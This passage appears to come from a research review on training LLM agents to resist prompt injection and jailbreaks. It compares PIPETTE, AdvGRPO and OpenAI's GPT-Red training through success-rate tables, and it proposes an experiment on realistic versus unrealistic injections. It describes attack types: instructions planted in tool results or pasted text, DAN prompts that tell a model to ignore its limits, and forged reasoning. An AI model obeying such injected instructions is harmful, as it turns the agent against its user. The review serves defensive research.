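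The trend favours the reward, and the attacks moved away from familiar techniques as intended. But the final difference is only five percentage points, and the rewarded attacker's last phase did no better than the unrewarded attacker's first. The 30-point gap after the first phase also suggests that these results vary a lot for reasons unrelated to how many techniques the attacker has found.

Variety in where an attack appears matters too. Damianakis and Psounis describe an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training early versions to recognize injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A collection of attacks could cover every technique in PIAtlas and still miss this weakness, because PIAtlas doesn't account for where an attack appears.

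### How well PIPETTE's defenders hold up

PIPETTE also changes how the defending agent learns. Before each action, the agent has to check whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether its planned tool calls serve the user's request. Training then adjusts the credit for each token the agent writes, giving more to tokens it would be more likely to write when told to ignore the injection than when told to obey it.

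He and colleagues tested the complete method on the same 40 scenarios. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also retrain the model. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to rank instructions by authority.

| Model | Defence | TAP's success rate | Genetic search's success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
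| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

PIPETTE had almost no effect on performance on ordinary tasks, but while TAP was attacking, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task less often with PIPETTE (87.5% of scenarios) than without it (97.5%). Fixed injections rarely worked on any of the PIPETTE agents. Across five types of injection, they succeeded 0.43% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.24% on GPT-OSS-20B.

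An attacker could probably achieve more than the worst result, 10%. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the injections for both searches, its instructions were not adapted to PIPETTE, and the searches stopped after about 250 attempts. PIPETTE-Red also attacked only the original models, so it could not find weaknesses that the retraining created.

He and colleagues tested what the new training method contributes by removing parts of it while keeping PIPETTE-Red's attacks. They ran the test on Qwen3-4B, with ChatInject as the attack.

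| Defender training | ChatInject's success rate | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With reasoning checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With checks and token-level credit | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE-Red's attacks accounts for nearly all of the drop in ChatInject's success, and the additions to that training mainly keep the agent useful. However, ChatInject is a fixed attack, and after the same kind of training, Qwen3-4B was still vulnerable to the strongest of the three test attacks in 20% of scenarios.

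An ablation in the earlier paper changes the attacks instead. The genetic search still succeeded in 50.0% of scenarios against a defender trained by reinforcement learning on fixed injections alone. Training on a learned attacker's injections lowered this to 17.5%, and He and colleagues' full method, which adds reasoning checks, lowered it to 7.5%. The learned attacks made the largest difference, but they had already worked on the undefended model, so they were probably stronger than the fixed ones as well as more varied.

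Some of the supporting figures also need checking. Fixed attacks succeed 4.19% of the time against the defender trained on learned attacks, and that defender completes 51.2% of users' tasks under attack. Both numbers also appear in another table for a differently trained model, which may be a copying error.

### AdvGRPO's defender

AdvGRPO shows how robust a defender can become when it trains against an attacker that repeats itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to resist an attacker that learned alongside it, and compared it with defenders from two other methods that also train the two together. The table gives the success rates of four sets of jailbreaks and harmful requests. WildJailbreak comes from the WildTeaming project, and DAN prompts tell a model to ignore its usual limits.

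| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

AdvGRPO's better defender matched AdvGame on HarmBench and nearly matched it on WildGuardTest. But DAN prompts still worked on it 24% of the time, and WildJailbreak's attacks worked 21% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range of fictional framings may explain these failures, but they didn't test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker.

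Self-RedTeam's results complicate that explanation. Liu and colleagues designed its self-play partly to keep attacks varied, yet its defender did worse than AdvGRPO's on all four sets. The methods differ in many ways, and nobody has directly compared how varied their attacks are, but variety evidently isn't enough to make up for other weaknesses in training.

An attacker that is too weak may produce a less robust defender. AdvGRPO's larger attacker produced the more resistant defender. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the attacker's preliminary training, the average success rate of DAN prompts rose from 22.9% to 29.4%. They explain that a defender facing a poor attacker wins too easily to learn much.

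The defender trained against the larger attacker was more resistant, but it answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, 88.8% compared with 99.2% before training. Its scores for knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

### GPT-5.6 and the attacker that tested it

OpenAI has trained a production model this way. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each high-level domain, such as web search, and everything involving agentic coding. At the end of training, GPT-5.6's robustness scores on these held-out tests ranged from just over 50% on one test to 89% on another. Grading errors and ambiguous cases make a perfect score impossible on some of the tests.

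GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of a set of attacks that forge the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. In the scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection challenge, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and was below 4% against GPT-5.6.

These are large gains, but Wallace and colleagues can't say which feature of GPT-Red's attacks produced them. The attacks were numerous and varied, and they had passed validity checks. GPT-5.6 also had newer general training than the models it was compared with, and OpenAI had been training on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2. No published version of GPT-5.6 was trained without GPT-Red's attacks, or on the same number of narrower ones.

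A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues isolates the benefit of training the attacker. They trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could practise on the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender. But it was probably stronger than the fixed attackers, and it kept adapting to the defender, so the benefit may not have come from variety.

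Much of the test also came from GPT-Red, which wrote the held-out stronger attacks, the new attacks in the challenge scenarios, and five of the six benchmarks for direct injections. Any kind of attack that GPT-Red never learned would be missing from both the training and these tests, so a weakness to it would not lower GPT-5.6's scores.

GPT-5.6 resisted the replayed human attacks from the 2025 challenge and outperformed GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, a set of attacks written by players of an online game. These results show that its robustness extends beyond GPT-Red's style of attack, at least when the attacks are fixed.

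### Would unrealistic attacks teach the same lesson?

None of the experiments on PIPETTE, AdvGRPO or GPT-Red varies realism while holding the number and variety of attacks fixed. He et al. put every injection where the benchmark allows one. Wallace et al. gave invalid attacks no reward and didn't report training a defender on attacks that break the rules.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested text classifiers, botnet detectors and malware detectors. It found that training on unrealistic attacks, which take little compute to generate, can protect a model against realistic ones, but only under certain conditions. Agents might behave differently from these models. Training on impossible injections could still teach an agent to check its actions against the user's request, or it could teach the agent to distrust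 text that outsiders can't alter.

An experiment could settle this for one kind of realism, whether an outsider could put the text where it appears:

1. Collect several thousand injections and place each one in two positions, once in the body of a web page and once in a status field that only the search tool can write.
2. Keep the injections that work in both positions. The two training sets then have the same texts, techniques, tasks and number of attacks.
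3. Train copies of the same model on each set, with the same method and several random starting points.
4. Attack every copy with injections that an outsider could place, written by people and by an attacker that had no part in the training, and measure how well the copies do ordinary tasks.

Researchers could test the effect of variety by repeating the procedure with the same number of injections, all using one technique. This would give four training sets and show whether realism matters more when the attacks are less varied.

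The test would need about 200 independent scenarios for each agent, far more than 40, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 10%. If the agents trained on impossible attacks proved just as robust and useful, developers could relax the rules on placement when generating training data and enforce them only when measuring risk.
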